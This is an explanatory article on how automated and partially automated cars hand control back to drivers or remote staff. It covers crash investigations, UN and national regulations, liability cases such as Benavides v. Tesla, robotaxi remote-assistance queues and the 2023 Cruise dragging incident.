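Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, works on city streets as well as motorways. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded an investigation into how FSD performs when glare, dust and other conditions obscure its cameras. According to Digital Trends, the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and followed nine crashes, one of them fatal.

NHTSA is examining whether the car detects when visibility is too poor for its cameras, and whether it warns the driver adequately. If it doesn't, the system could fail without the driver knowing. Fog or low sun can also make a hazard hard for the driver to see, so the driver may be relying on the car when it is least reliable. NHTSA has said that the available data raise concerns, but it has not reached a final finding.

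In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating reports that Teslas using FSD had gone straight on from turn-only lanes, and that some had moved into lanes for oncoming traffic with little notice to the driver. It is assessing whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond. These reports concern cars that do something wrong rather than fail to act. Such mistakes are difficult to supervise because the road ahead is clear until the car starts to turn the wheel.

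#### Cars that stopped in live lanes

A car can also become a hazard by stopping on a motorway. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes that the news site Electrek matched to reports Tesla filed with NHTSA. On 6 October 2025, a Model 3 was standing in the centre lane of a Florida motorway when a lorry hit it and pushed it into another. On 31 October, a pickup truck ran into the back of a Model 3 that had stopped on a motorway in Arizona. Both Tesla drivers died. Both reports state that driver assistance was engaged and the car's speed was zero.

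Tesla blacked out the description of each crash and the software version, so outsiders can't tell why the cars stopped. The drivers may have stopped responding, and the cars may then have reached the last stage of their alerts and stopped in the lane, as BlueCruise can also do. Or the software may have stopped them for an obstacle that wasn't there.

If the first explanation is right, the cars followed a protocol that protected nobody. A stationary car in a motorway lane at night is the same hazard that the Ford failed to detect in San Antonio. A system that stops the car as a last resort can therefore create a hazard that another manufacturer's system can't handle.

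NHTSA has closed a separate inquiry into Teslas that slowed suddenly at speed with nothing ahead, citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", though it did not rule out a defect. Sudden slowing is less dangerous than standing still in a lane, so the inquiry is little help in understanding these two deaths.

#### Fairfield: an unconfirmed case

Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a marked closure on a motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two police officers. According to Digital Trends, the driver told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged. Investigators have not independently confirmed that FSD was on at the time.

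If the driver's account is true, the main issue is whether the car detected that he was asleep and tried to wake him. According to Tesla's manual, its camera-based monitoring doesn't activate in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. If the account is false, he may simply have fallen asleep while driving. The car's data could show whether his account is true. Until it does, the crash isn't evidence about FSD.

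### Inattention, or something that looks like it?

Sorting these cases by the four kinds of late intervention shows how often the car gave no useful request:

| Case | Kind of lateness | Main cause that investigators named |
|---|---|---|
| San Antonio | No request; the alerts concerned attention, not the Honda | Distraction and overreliance |
| Philadelphia | No request, or a warning in the last 0.2 s | Impairment and distraction |
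| Tempe | Late request, 0.2 s before impact | Operator's distraction |
| Anhui | Late request, 2 to 4 s before impact | None in Xiaomi's account |
| Autopilot and emergency vehicles | No request, or a handover in the last second | Inadequate safeguards against foreseeable misuse |
| FSD in poor visibility | No request or a late one, if the suspected defect exists | Investigation still open |
| Teslas stopped in live lanes | Unknown; possibly an unanswered request | None made public |
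| Fairfield | Unknown; possibly an unanswered request | Unconfirmed |

In San Antonio, Philadelphia and Tempe, investigators mainly blamed the inattention of the person in the driving seat rather than unclear rules. They had good evidence, including gaze data, a photograph and records of video streaming on a phone. Each person also had a clear duty to watch the road.

No case in the table plainly involves an unclear request, but this may be partly because of what cars record. A log can show that a chime sounded 8 seconds before impact, but not whether the driver took it to mean "glance up" or "something may be in front of you". Drivers can't always tell investigators either, because they may have died, may not remember, or may have a legal reason not to answer.

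The test investigators apply also favours inattention as an explanation. They ask whether an attentive driver could have avoided the crash, and if the hazard was visible for 10 seconds, the answer is nearly always yes. This shows that the driver wasn't attentive enough, but not whether the reason was misplaced trust or carelessness, and the NTSB's term "overreliance" covers both.

### Why crash counts can't rank manufacturers

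Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within the previous 30 seconds. These include crashes in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed or a vehicle needed towing. The 30-second window covers crashes in which the system switched off just before impact.

By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85 per cent of the total. According to the NTSB, one other manufacturer had reported 99, another 60, and the rest no more than 35 each. Manufacturers can report only the crashes they know about, so these counts don't establish that Tesla's system is by far the most dangerous.

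Tesla learned of 83 per cent of its reported crashes from data that the cars sent automatically. Ford's cars didn't transmit whether an airbag had deployed, and vehicle data was the listed source for only 2 of its 35 reports. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company.

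Suppose two manufacturers each have 500 reportable crashes. If the first learns of 90 per cent of them and the second learns of 10 per cent, they will report 450 and 50. The first system will look nine times as dangerous as the second, although their cars crashed equally often.

Even Tesla's count is incomplete. NHTSA noted in 2024 that the company mostly received data from crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a seat-belt tensioner, and that airbags deploy in only about 18 per cent of the crashes that US police record.

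Even complete crash counts would not be enough, because nobody outside the companies knows how far people drive with each system switched on. The NTSB asked for that mileage in 2017, but NHTSA has not required it. Crash rates also depend on where a system is used. One that works only on mapped motorways should have fewer crashes per mile than one that drivers also use in towns, even if the two are equally good at the same task. In April, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify their manufacturer of reportable crashes, which would fix the undercounting but would not provide the missing mileage.

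A fairer approach is to compare similar cars with and without partial automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, did this for certain Nissan and BMW models. According to the NTSB's summary of the 2024 study, cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates than cars with only collision-avoidance features. The models dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not hold for newer systems, but it doesn't depend on which manufacturers learn about their cars' crashes.

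## What do vehicle rules require before control passes to the driver?

The attention alerts in the San Antonio Ford used two time limits that also appear in UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems. A car may wait at most 5 seconds before warning a driver who is looking away, and a glance must last at least 0.2 seconds to count as looking back.

Governments write these rules through a forum at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Countries that apply a regulation approve each type of car before it goes on sale and recognise one another's approvals. The United States doesn't use this system.

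### Ten seconds at Level 3

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a form of Level 3 driving on motorways and similar roads. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. These systems could originally drive at up to 60 km/h. The limit rose to 130 km/h in January 2023, according to *UN R157*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

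The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand, and sets out this timeline:

| Time after the demand starts | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Give a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and suspend built-in screens the driver was using for other activities |
| By 4 s | Make the signal stronger and, if the car is moving, include one the driver can feel |
| From 10 s | Start a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver hasn't taken over |
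| Until it stops | Slow down, normally at no more than 4 m/s², with the hazard lights on |

The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver to take over. It is allowed to slow down but normally not to stop. The regulation sets no deadline for starting the minimal risk manoeuvre.

The driver therefore has at least 10 seconds before the car gives up waiting, but not necessarily 10 seconds before the hazard. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the request early enough to wait, get no answer and still stop in time. At 120 km/h, that takes

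33.3 × 10 + 33.3² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 472 m

At a constant speed, the driver would cover that distance in about 14 seconds, which is the time budget.

For an unplanned event, the car does not have to issue the takeover request until it detects the problem, so the hazard may be much closer. To protect the driver, the car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which the system operates. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or steer without waiting for the driver. These requirements did not apply to the Level 2 Ford in San Antonio.

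The 10-second minimum also doesn't apply after a severe failure, such as the loss of an essential control unit. The car is then allowed to start the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately, and it might no longer be able to meet all the regulation's other requirements.

In Kuehn and colleagues' simulator, over 90 per cent of the distracted drivers switched off the automation within ten seconds, but a smaller share checked a mirror and their speed in that time.

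#### Is the driver able to answer?

The car must also check that the driver could respond. It looks for signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it doesn't detect at least two such signs within 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and it issues a transition demand at most 15 seconds later. If a driver falls asleep and the car uses all of that time, the minimal risk manoeuvre can't start until 55 seconds after the last sign of availability. At 120 km/h, the car would travel 1.8 kilometres in that time.

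Drivers can take over by using the off control, or by steering, braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. During a transition demand, the car may also hand over when the driver holds the wheel, but only if the driver also appears attentive. Manufacturers choose the design of the off control, and nearly all the drivers in Kim's road study had trouble with theirs.

### Three warnings at Level 2

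UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires cars to monitor both the driver's eyes and hands, and to give these warnings:

- An *eyes-on request* tells the driver to look at the road. It combines a visual signal with a sound or a signal the driver can feel, unless the car can tell that the driver has seen the visual one.
- A *hands-on request* tells the driver to hold the wheel, and may begin with a visual signal alone.
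- A *direct control alert* tells the driver to steer, or to steer and control the speed, immediately and without assistance. It continues until the driver does so.

Here are the latest times for these warnings at speeds above 10 km/h, beside those for Level 3:

| | Level 3: takeover request | Level 2: eyes off the road | Level 2: hands off, eyes on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time starts when | The request begins | The driver looks away | The driver lets go |
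| First warning | 0 s | By 5 s | By 10 s |
| Stronger warning | By 4 s | By 8 s | By 20 s |
| Instruction to take control | 0 s | By 13 s | No separate time |
| Car begins to stop by itself | Not before 10 s, except after a severe failure | By 18 s | By 30 s |

The last row lists a minimum for Level 3, where the car must give the driver time to return to driving, and maximums for Level 2, where the car must not let the driver stop supervising it.

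The Level 2 times depend on the driver's behaviour, not on how close a hazard is. The stationary Honda in San Antonio was in view for about 12 seconds. A driver who looked away as it appeared and did not look back could have hit it a second before the regulation required a direct control alert.

Manufacturers must have a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods, such as requiring a longer look at the road, but they can decide what that strategy is. They may also skip or combine warning stages, so drivers can't assume that another car will warn them in the same order.

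According to the regulation, current monitoring can't directly detect when a driver's mind is elsewhere. Drivers like those on Volvo's test track, who looked at an obstacle while waiting for the car to brake, would therefore get no eyes-on request.

#### When the system reaches its limits

Regulation 171 is less exact about failures and limits. The car must notify the driver immediately when it detects that it has passed a limit, and "with appropriate lead time" when it detects one approaching. But it only has to "aim to" detect its limits, a phrase the regulation uses for things a system may not always be able to do. Manufacturers must document any limits the car can't detect and convince the approval authority that the system is still safe.

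If the whole system fails, the rules require only a visual signal, though the car must also reduce its assistance gradually if that is safe. Drivers in experiments took over more slowly when the only signal was visual. If the car reaches a limit and starts to drift over a lane marking without any steering from the driver, it must add a sound or a signal the driver can feel.

Drivers can always override the system. Turning the wheel must take no more than 50 newtons of force, about the weight of 5 kilograms. If the driver brakes harder than the system, the car must not resume speed control until the driver asks it to, but it resumes on its own after the driver has pressed the accelerator. The regulation is less clear about whether automated steering resumes after the driver has steered around something. Two cars could therefore behave differently and both comply. This kind of difference surprised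 the driver in the four-mode example.

If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must come to a safe stop. On a motorway, a car that can change lanes with the driver's confirmation must also be able to move to a slower or emergency lane where this is possible and safe. This reduces the danger of stopping in a live lane but doesn't remove it. If the car has to do this more than once in a trip, the manufacturer must disable the system until the next trip.

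#### Hands-free driving and Tesla's approval

The 2024 text reserved space for rules on hands-free driving and on manoeuvres that the car starts by itself. A proposal from April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would let cars withhold hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that, at an earlier meeting, Norway's representative welcomed better driver monitoring but warned that these extensions might bring Level 2 too close to automated driving. Carsten and Martens had made a similar point about how the two levels feel to drivers.

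Tesla used another route into Europe. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which remains a Level 2 system, under Regulation 171 and an EU exemption for technology that existing rules don't cover. Approval under the exemption is at first valid only in the country that grants it, but other EU countries may choose to accept it.

### Why SAE's levels contain no seconds

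SAE's standard, J3016, defines terms and roles. It describes a Level 3 system as one that issues a "timely" request to intervene and disengages an appropriate time afterwards, but it gives no number of seconds for either. A system that gives drivers 5 seconds and one that gives them 30 could both be Level 3.

This is deliberate, because J3016 classifies systems and sets no requirements for vehicles. Engineers need a name for a system before they can test whether it is safe, and a badly designed Level 3 system is still Level 3. UNECE cites J3016 to identify the systems in Regulation 171 as Level 2, then sets its own warning times. A manufacturer that says its car "meets Level 3" has described how driving tasks are divided between the driver and the system, but hasn't shown that the driver has enough time to take over.

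### The new UN regulation

The UN forum approved a broader regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. According to a United Nations notice dated 30 July (2026), the draft, numbered 185, will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it can't take effect before late January 2027. The forum also approved a companion text for countries with other approval systems, including the United States.

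Some systems under these rules need a fallback user, a person who takes over on request. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post from a vehicle-security company, explains that the car must check that this person is ready before handing over control. If nobody is available or responds, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", such as a safe stop.

Some governments already want to clarify how this works. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a set of amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises:

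- *When a handover starts.* They say the text doesn't clearly define this. They want to establish that telling the user to prepare does not start the handover, so that preparation time doesn't use up the time for taking over.
- *How the car warns.* Signals would have to use more than one sense and continue until the handover ends. They would become stronger if the user wasn't responding as expected.
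- *Who controls the car.* The system would keep the car under safe control until the handover was complete, reducing its own inputs gradually as the user took over. It could increase them again if the car began to respond unsafely.
- *What counts as ready.* The user would have to be in a position to operate the controls and respond appropriately to the handover. This would replace a requirement to touch the steering wheel.
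- *What happens without an answer.* When the time ran out, the system would have to cancel the handover and bring the car to a safe condition.

They also want the car to suspend, when the handover starts, any activities it provides that are allowed only because it is driving itself. Music and navigation, which drivers may also use when driving manually, could continue. Regulation 157 already requires a similar suspension for built-in screens, and a stronger signal within 4 seconds. The newer regulation appears less definite on these points than the one it builds on.

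### What the rules leave open

An escalation protocol must answer six questions. Regulations 157 and 171 answer them only in part:

| Question | What the rules fix | Left to the manufacturer | Left to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the call? | Level 3: planned and unplanned events, failures and an unavailable driver. Level 2: inattention and detected limits | Identifying the system's limits | Level 2: every hazard the car misses |
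| What does the signal mean? | Take over, look, or hold the wheel | Most of the wording and sounds | Working out what is wrong outside |
| How does it escalate? | Latest times for stronger warnings | How much stronger; at Level 2, which stages to skip | None |
| How much time is there? | Level 3: normally 10 s before the car starts to stop | What is "sufficient" or "appropriate" before a hazard | Whether there is time to check the mirrors |
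| Who controls the car meanwhile? | Level 3: the system. Level 2: the driver is responsible throughout | How gradually assistance ends | Level 2: noticing that assistance has ended |
| What if nobody answers? | The car stops | Where and how it stops, within limits | None |

Regulators deliberately left open much of what must happen before control passes to the driver. In March 2026, Japan's representative said that the draft of the new regulation relied more on manufacturers' safety management, their safety cases and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Regulation 171 is similarly meant to be technologically neutral, so that it can cover features that work in different ways.

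There is a good argument against requiring a fixed minimum time for takeovers. The time a driver needs depends on the traffic, the warning and what the driver was doing, so one number can't suit every takeover. A manufacturer might also treat the minimum as a target, offering 10 seconds because the law requires it, even if its own tests showed that some drivers needed 15.

This approach is weak because it depends entirely on the quality of the manufacturer's evidence. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance on how many tests of the fallback response are "sufficient". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that the Commission encouraged manufacturers to justify the number they chose, but removed references to user numbers and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size.

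Those methods matter because failed takeovers may be rare. If *n* people are tested and all of them take over in time, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A perfect result with 60 people is compatible with failure in 5 per cent of takeovers. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 people, all of whom must take over in time. A manufacturer may have good reasons to test fewer, particularly if the car can stop safely by itself, but an authority should want to see this calculation.

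The guidance may also arrive after the regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the UN forum won't vote on the guidance before March 2027.

### The United States has no federal takeover standard

No US federal safety standard specifies how long a Level 2 or Level 3 car must give its driver to take over. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the existing standards, and NHTSA mainly acts through enforcement and defect investigations once cars are on the road (Consumer Reports, 2026).

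NHTSA asked for public comments on the UN draft in January 2026. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the car industry, supported adopting it internationally but objected to using much of its wording in US law. Federal standards must be objective and measurable so that manufacturers can tell whether they comply. The UN requirement to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" doesn't specify how to measure that.

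The UN regulation's open wording makes it adaptable but also difficult to turn into a US standard. A fixed rule, such as one requiring a stronger signal within 4 seconds, would be much easier to test.

NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. The proposed topics include the design of the interface between car and user, and the comment period is due to close in July 2027. Consumer Reports wants crash reports to state whether an automated system issued a request for someone to intervene. Without that information, investigators can't easily tell whether the system failed to issue a request or the person didn't respond to one.

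### China is approving Level 3 cars case by case

China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems in September 2025, after the Xiaomi crash in Anhui drew attention to how drivers use them. The draft would require the systems to monitor drivers and respond when they disengage.

In December 2025, the ministry approved its first two Level 3 models, from Changan and BAIC's Arcfox brand, for specified roads in Chongqing and Beijing. The Changan could drive itself at up to 50 km/h and the Arcfox at up to 80 km/h. At those speeds, a car travels less far during each second of delay than it would at the 130 km/h that Regulation 157 allows. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the country's national rules for automated driving would build on the UN draft but add more detailed provisions.

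### Who answers for a failed takeover?

National laws differ on whether a driver breaks the law by responding too slowly, and a timeline for the car doesn't by itself determine this.

#### Britain: immunity until the time runs out

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the person in the driving seat of some self-driving cars the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, this person generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives, but they remain responsible for other matters, such as insurance.

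If the car issues a transition demand, the user's immunity lasts until they take control or the transition period ends. The Act doesn't set that period in seconds, but the requirements for authorising a car must ensure that the user has enough time to prepare and take over, and that the car can respond safely if they don't. A user who hasn't taken control by the end of the period can once again be prosecuted as a driver, but the company behind the system is also responsible for how the car responds.

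In June 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. Under the earlier system, Britain lists cars that can drive without a person controlling or monitoring them. Cars approved under Regulation 157 for use in the UK should qualify, although officials decide case by case, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

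#### Germany: a duty to notice

Germany's Road Traffic Act lets drivers turn their attention away from the road during Level 3 driving, but they must stay alert enough to take over. They must take over without delay when the system issues a request, or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer be used as intended. A driver who ignores a burst tyre because the car hasn't issued a request may therefore be at fault.

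In German civil law, "without delay" means without culpable hesitation, not within a fixed number of seconds. A driver may therefore comply if they take 8 seconds to respond sensibly, but not if they take 6 because they wanted to finish a message. The law also requires the system to give the driver "sufficient" time.

Injured people can usually claim from the vehicle's keeper whether or not the driver was at fault. The driver is also liable unless they can show they weren't at fault. To help settle disputes over fault, the law requires cars to record when control changes between driver and system and when the system requests a takeover.

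#### Benavides v. Tesla: the blame divided

The best-known US case involved a Level 2 system. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, went through a junction and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured. The driver, George McGee, had Autopilot on but was overriding its speed control with the accelerator, and he had bent down to look for his phone.

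Tesla blamed McGee alone. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal.

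The verdict shows that a Level 2 manufacturer can owe damages even when the driver had a clear duty to watch the road and was overriding part of the system. It doesn't bind other juries or set a standard for takeover requests.

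## What changes when the human is in a control room or resting?

A robotaxi has nobody in the driving seat, so when its software can't decide what to do, it contacts a person in an office that may be thousands of kilometres away. *Order to Adopt*, the regulations that California's Department of Motor Vehicles finalised in April 2026, distinguishes two jobs this person might do. A *remote assistant* gives the vehicle information or advice while it keeps driving itself. A *remote driver* steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time.

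Communication delays matter much more for remote driving than for remote advice. In remote driving, the picture has to travel from the car to the driver, and the driver's command has to travel back. If the delay is 250 milliseconds each way, a car at 30 mph covers 6.7 metres in that time, not counting the driver's reaction time. At 10 mph it covers 2.2 metres. Advice can arrive several seconds late without causing a crash if the car can drive safely or wait somewhere safe until then.

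In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can't drive the trucks. Tesla replied that staff may take direct control as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 mph and never exceeding 10 mph. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, said it had never used remote driving. But it has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo had used this tool only in training, but it blurs the boundary between advising and driving a little.

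### How a robotaxi calls for help

A call for remote assistance usually goes through six steps:

1. *Trigger.* The car's software finds a situation ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure, and sends a request.
2. *Queue.* The request waits for a free assistant with the right training.
3. *Connection.* Video and other data reach the assistant.
4. *Understanding.* The assistant, who wasn't watching this car a moment ago, works out what is happening around it.
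5. *Answer.* The assistant answers a question, approves the car's plan or suggests another path.
6. *Action.* The car checks the advice against its sensors, then follows, delays or rejects it.

According to Waymo's letter to the senator, the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds", and the car's software resolves most requests before anyone answers. The company did not give the longest wait. Motional's cars typically stop or slow to a very low speed before requesting help, so a long wait is more likely to leave them blocking other road users.

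*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compares the companies' connection delays. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. The report treats these delays as a serious risk. They could be one for remote driving, but half a second adds little to the time an assistant needs to understand an unfamiliar scene. The time a vehicle waits in the queue for an assistant matters more, and the companies disclosed very little about it. All seven refused to say how often their staff intervene.

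Waymo reported having about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles. Roughly half of its assistants were in the Philippines. These figures give a rough estimate of one assistant for every 43 vehicles, or fewer vehicles per assistant if some were parked.

The companies say their vehicles can stay safe without a human response. If nobody answers, an Aurora truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, and a Waymo that loses its connection should drive on until it finds a place to stop. This is a better fallback than most Level 2 cars have, but it doesn't help if the software hasn't detected the problem. Waymo's assistants don't watch cars between requests, so there may be no human supervising when that happens.

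### A wrong answer from the control room

Remote assistance can also turn a correct decision into a mistake. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that the car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

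The companies told Markey that their vehicles can reject unsafe advice. That protects against an assistant who suggests driving through an obstacle the sensors can detect. But this car had requested help because its software was uncertain about the bus, so it had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied an outdated picture. The first explanation seems unlikely because the assistant worked in Michigan, and the Waymo staff who hold foreign licences are in the Philippines. The second also seems unlikely because the bus was stationary with its stop arms still out when the car passed. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Whatever it was, waiting for a second person to check would have delayed the car by about a minute.

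### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30 per cent of San Francisco. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The surge in requests created a backlog, and some of the delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service and directed the cars to pull over and park.

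The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. SFCTA, the county transport authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the same figure with stops mistaken for cars, since one car could stop several times. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

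The city couldn't easily reach the control room either. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes. At a hearing the following March, the company apologised but declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to vehicles or how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. His criticism of the staffing and planning is fair, but the software's rule for requesting help also contributed. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was smaller. Each request may have been reasonable alone, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars uncertain about the same thing at once. Waymo's remedy includes software that gives the cars information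 about regional power cuts so they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively.

### Ten assistants and a tenfold surge

A simple queueing example shows how quickly a well-staffed control room can fail. Suppose a company has 500 cars on the road and 10 assistants. Calls take 30 seconds on average, though some take much longer, so the 10 assistants can handle 20 calls a minute. Calls arrive independently, and the assistants answer them in the order they arrive. These numbers are invented and don't describe Waymo.

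On a normal day there are 6 calls a minute. The average number of assistants busy at once is the call rate multiplied by the call length:

6 × 0.5 = 3

With 10 assistants available, hardly anyone waits. The standard formula for such queues, known as Erlang C, gives the probability *C* that all the assistants are busy when a call arrives. The average wait is then

*C* × *s* / (*n* − *a*)

where *s* is the average call length, *n* the number of assistants and *a* the average number busy.

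| Calls per minute | Assistants needed on average | Chance that a call must wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (normal) | 3 | 0.1% | Practically none |
| 18 (three times normal) | 9 | 67% | 20 s |
| 60 (ten times normal) | 30 | Nearly 100% | Grows as the surge continues |

Even when calls triple, only about 1 per cent wait more than two minutes. But at ten times the normal rate, 60 calls arrive each minute and the assistants can answer only 20, so the queue initially grows by nearly 40 cars a minute.

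It doesn't grow forever, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send another call. At the surge rate, each moving car calls once every 8.3 minutes. The queue stops growing when the moving cars generate only 20 calls a minute, which happens when 167 are moving. Another 10 are getting help, so the other 323 are waiting, and at 20 calls a minute each waits about 16 minutes. A car that calls *t* minutes into the surge waits approximately

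16.2 × (1 − e^(−*t*/8.3)) minutes

| Call comes this long after the surge begins | Wait |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.8 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 11.3 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 15.7 minutes |

#### How long can a stopped car wait?

There is no agreed limit on how long a car may wait. Suppose the limit is two minutes for a car blocking a city street, the length of stop that officials counted in San Francisco. In the example, any car that calls more than about 66 seconds after the surge begins would wait longer than that. If a manager noticed the problem after five minutes, nearly 150 cars would already be waiting.

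Stopping to wait for help is far more dangerous in a live motorway lane. If another vehicle arrives in that lane every 5 seconds, six drivers must avoid the stopped car during a single 30-second call, even if an assistant answers immediately. No realistic number of assistants makes that safe, so the car has to be able to leave the lane by itself.

On city streets, the company could add assistants, but it would need more than 30 to keep the queue short during the surge. It could instead change the software so that cars send fewer unnecessary requests. Cutting the surge from 60 calls a minute to 18 would bring the average wait back to 20 seconds without hiring anyone. Waymo's update takes this second approach. It should help in another power cut but may not help in an earthquake or flood that triggers requests for a different reason.

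The example is probably too optimistic because calls in a real emergency aren't independent. Stanford CIS points out that some stalled robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order. Calls also take longer when the surroundings are chaotic.

### The Cruise car that moved too soon

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

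Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In its statement on the firm's report, Cruise says the car had classified the impact as a collision with its side rather than its front. Pulling over was the wrong response because a person was trapped, which the software didn't detect, although it is often sensible after a side collision because it clears the road.

A remote assistant could have helped only if the car had waited. Even at walking pace, the car would cover 20 feet in four to five seconds, which is barely enough time for someone to open a video feed and understand it. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation couldn't establish exactly what Cruise's remote team saw that evening. Whatever they saw, the car's design didn't require their approval before it moved.

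California's DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash to officials by pausing the video before it showed the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and its robotaxi service closed.

By contrast, a Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica, California, braked and stopped in its lane almost immediately, according to the NTSB. A remote assistant called emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. The child, who had walked to the kerb, reported minor injuries.

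According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a collision alert should reach staff in about 100 milliseconds, but Waymo designed its cars to pull over after a collision "with or without" their confirmation. The letter doesn't explain how a car first checks that nobody is underneath. Requiring the car to stay still until someone has looked would be safer for a trapped pedestrian, but it would leave the car exposed to traffic for longer.

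### Rules for remote staff

California's new regulations address several of these failures. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, with staff who know the vehicle's situation. Both remote drivers and remote assistants must be able to immobilise a vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop. Assistants need a driving licence, which can be foreign. Remote drivers must have held a licence for three years and have no penalty points for negligent driving. Those driving heavy vehicles may work at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but other remote drivers have no such limit.

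The 30-second limit applies to calls from officials, not requests from vehicles. For vehicle requests, a company must describe its triggers, response times, and average and maximum connection delays in its safety case. The DMV can examine this information, but the company proposes what is acceptable.

Companies must also report when a vehicle gets stuck in a traffic lane, but only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that waits 15 minutes for advice and then drives away doesn't appear to count, so most of the 1,593 long stops during the power cut might have gone unreported.

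Britain's rules are less complete. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle with no user-in-charge will need a licensed operator, a company responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The Act leaves the detailed requirements to later regulations and doesn't settle the law on remote driving. In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, recommended prohibiting driving from beyond line of sight unless the vehicle has a safety driver on board or the company has special permission. It also recommended banning remote driving from abroad and protecting remote drivers from prosecution for faults they can't control, such as a lost connection.

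### One pilot flying, the other asleep

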